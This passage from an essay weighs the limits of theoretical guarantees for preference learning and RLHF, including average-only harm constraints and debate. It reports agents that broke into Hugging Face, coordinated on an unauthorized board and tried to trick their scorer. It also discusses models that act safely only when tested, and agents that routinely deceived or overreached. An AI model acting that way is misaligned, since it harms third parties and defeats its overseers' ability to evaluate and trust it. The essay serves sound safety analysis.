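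Giving disasters a hugely negative reward could make the average reflect them, but comparisons provide little information about the size of large reward gaps. Suppose a harmless mistake has a reward 10 lower than a good answer's, and a dangerous one has a reward 1,000 lower. Raters would choose the good answer over either one nearly every time. Comparing the two bad answers directly shows which is worse, but a gap of 990 produces practically the same choices as a gap of 20.

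Another approach is to collect separate labels for harm. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), raters compare some pairs of answers by quality and others by harm. The policy is then trained to maximize reward while keeping harm below a limit. This improves on a single comparison, in which each rater decides privately how much harm to accept for a more useful answer. The guarantees bound both the loss in reward and how far the policy may exceed the limit.

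But the limit applies only to average harm. Wei and colleagues first require every response to stay below the limit, then relax this requirement, as much earlier work does, because it is too hard to enforce with a neural network. Suppose the limit is 0, an ordinary answer has a harm score of −0.1 and a dangerous one has a harm score of 9. A model that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time has an average harm score of −0.009, so it meets the limit.

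As with rewards, comparisons don't determine the overall level of cost, so the developer has to fix it another way, for example by choosing one answer that is barely acceptable. In a second version, Wei and colleagues limit how often raters judge the policy's answers to be the more harmful ones. This frequency has a natural scale and doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, but it is still an average.

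Average-case guarantees are a problem for more ambitious methods too. According to the UK AI Security Institute, some debate protocols guarantee honesty in all but a small share of cases. The institute lists as open problems how to keep that share small once a system is in use and how to restrict what the system can do in those cases. It also asks whether something like online training could run on a system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. Kosoy's delegative agent avoids irreversible mistakes by asking an advisor, but it learns from the advisor's actions rather than from comparisons.

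### Models that cheat or notice a test

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked on the attack for several days and coordinated it on an unauthorized message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents also tried to trick the program that scored their work into accepting cheats.

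The incident had some precedent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power.

No theorem about comparison data applies to the Hugging Face incident. The theorems treat the reward as a fixed function that the policy can't change, but these agents tried to interfere with the scoring. A guarantee would also require comparisons that cover coordinated action by many agents over several days, and it is hard to see how raters could have provided them. If the agents' training rewarded them for passing automatic checks, assumptions about raters are irrelevant.

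METR wants investigators to find out what motives drove incidents like the Hugging Face one and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Knowing a policy's suboptimality wouldn't answer either question, because suboptimality depends only on how the policy behaves on average.

The theorems have a similar gap for models that behave well only when someone is testing them. Suppose one model always answers safely, and another does the same unless the prompt shows that the model is in real use. If raters see only prompts that look like tests, the two models give the same answers, get the same comparisons and have the same suboptimality. No amount of such data lets a learner tell them apart. The guarantee assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the data, so it fails for the second model.

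One could look for evidence inside the model instead. Wen and colleagues tried this with a method that had detected deliberately planted misbehaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

### Is better preference learning worth having anyway?

One reply is that later safety methods will need reliable preference learning. The UK AI Security Institute describes debate and task decomposition as ways to turn imperfect human ratings into stronger oversight. If a judge picks the better of two answers after hearing a debate, the verdict is a comparison, so results on sample size and coverage apply to it. If debate also helps the judge recognize the truth, the reward behind those verdicts will be closer to what people want.

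This is a good reason to study preference learning, but it leaves debate to solve the problem of fooled raters. It also doesn't apply to every later method, since the institute lists some that use no human ratings.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defends his early work on it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He doesn't regard all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and he expected simple versions to have problems because people struggle to evaluate the consequences of a system's actions.

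Some safety researchers worry that RLHF makes systems useful enough to deploy but doesn't give anyone good reason to trust them. RLHF's commercial success may also have sped up AI development. Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed, guessing that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was mostly responsible. Nobody can check this estimate, because we don't know how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF.

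Developers adopted DPO and mostly ignored the algorithms with stronger guarantees, which gives the critics some support. Those guarantees wouldn't have removed most of the risks above, but they addressed reliability more directly than the rest of this work did.

| Concern | Most relevant results | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Sample-size bounds, such as that of Wu and colleagues | The constants are too large for planning |
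| Raters who want different things | Distortion bounds for RLHF and Nash learning | A high average can still be bad for some people |
| Raters who see only part of what happened | Lang and colleagues on what RLHF learns from them | Developers don't know what raters believe |
| Raters who prefer agreement | Shapira and colleagues on when training amplifies it | The remedy needs a reliable detector of false beliefs |
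| Small reward errors that cause large losses | The √C·e/4 lower bound; pessimism and χPO; robust training | Errors on rare responses are hard to measure |
| Rare disasters | Limits on average harm, as in Wei and colleagues | No limit on the harm of each response |
| Irreversible mistakes | Kosoy's delegative learning | It needs a trustworthy advisor and doesn't use comparisons |
| Agents that interfere with their own scoring | None about comparison data | The theory treats the reward as out of the agent's reach |
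| Models that behave differently when tested | None about comparison data | The same comparisons fit safe and unsafe models |
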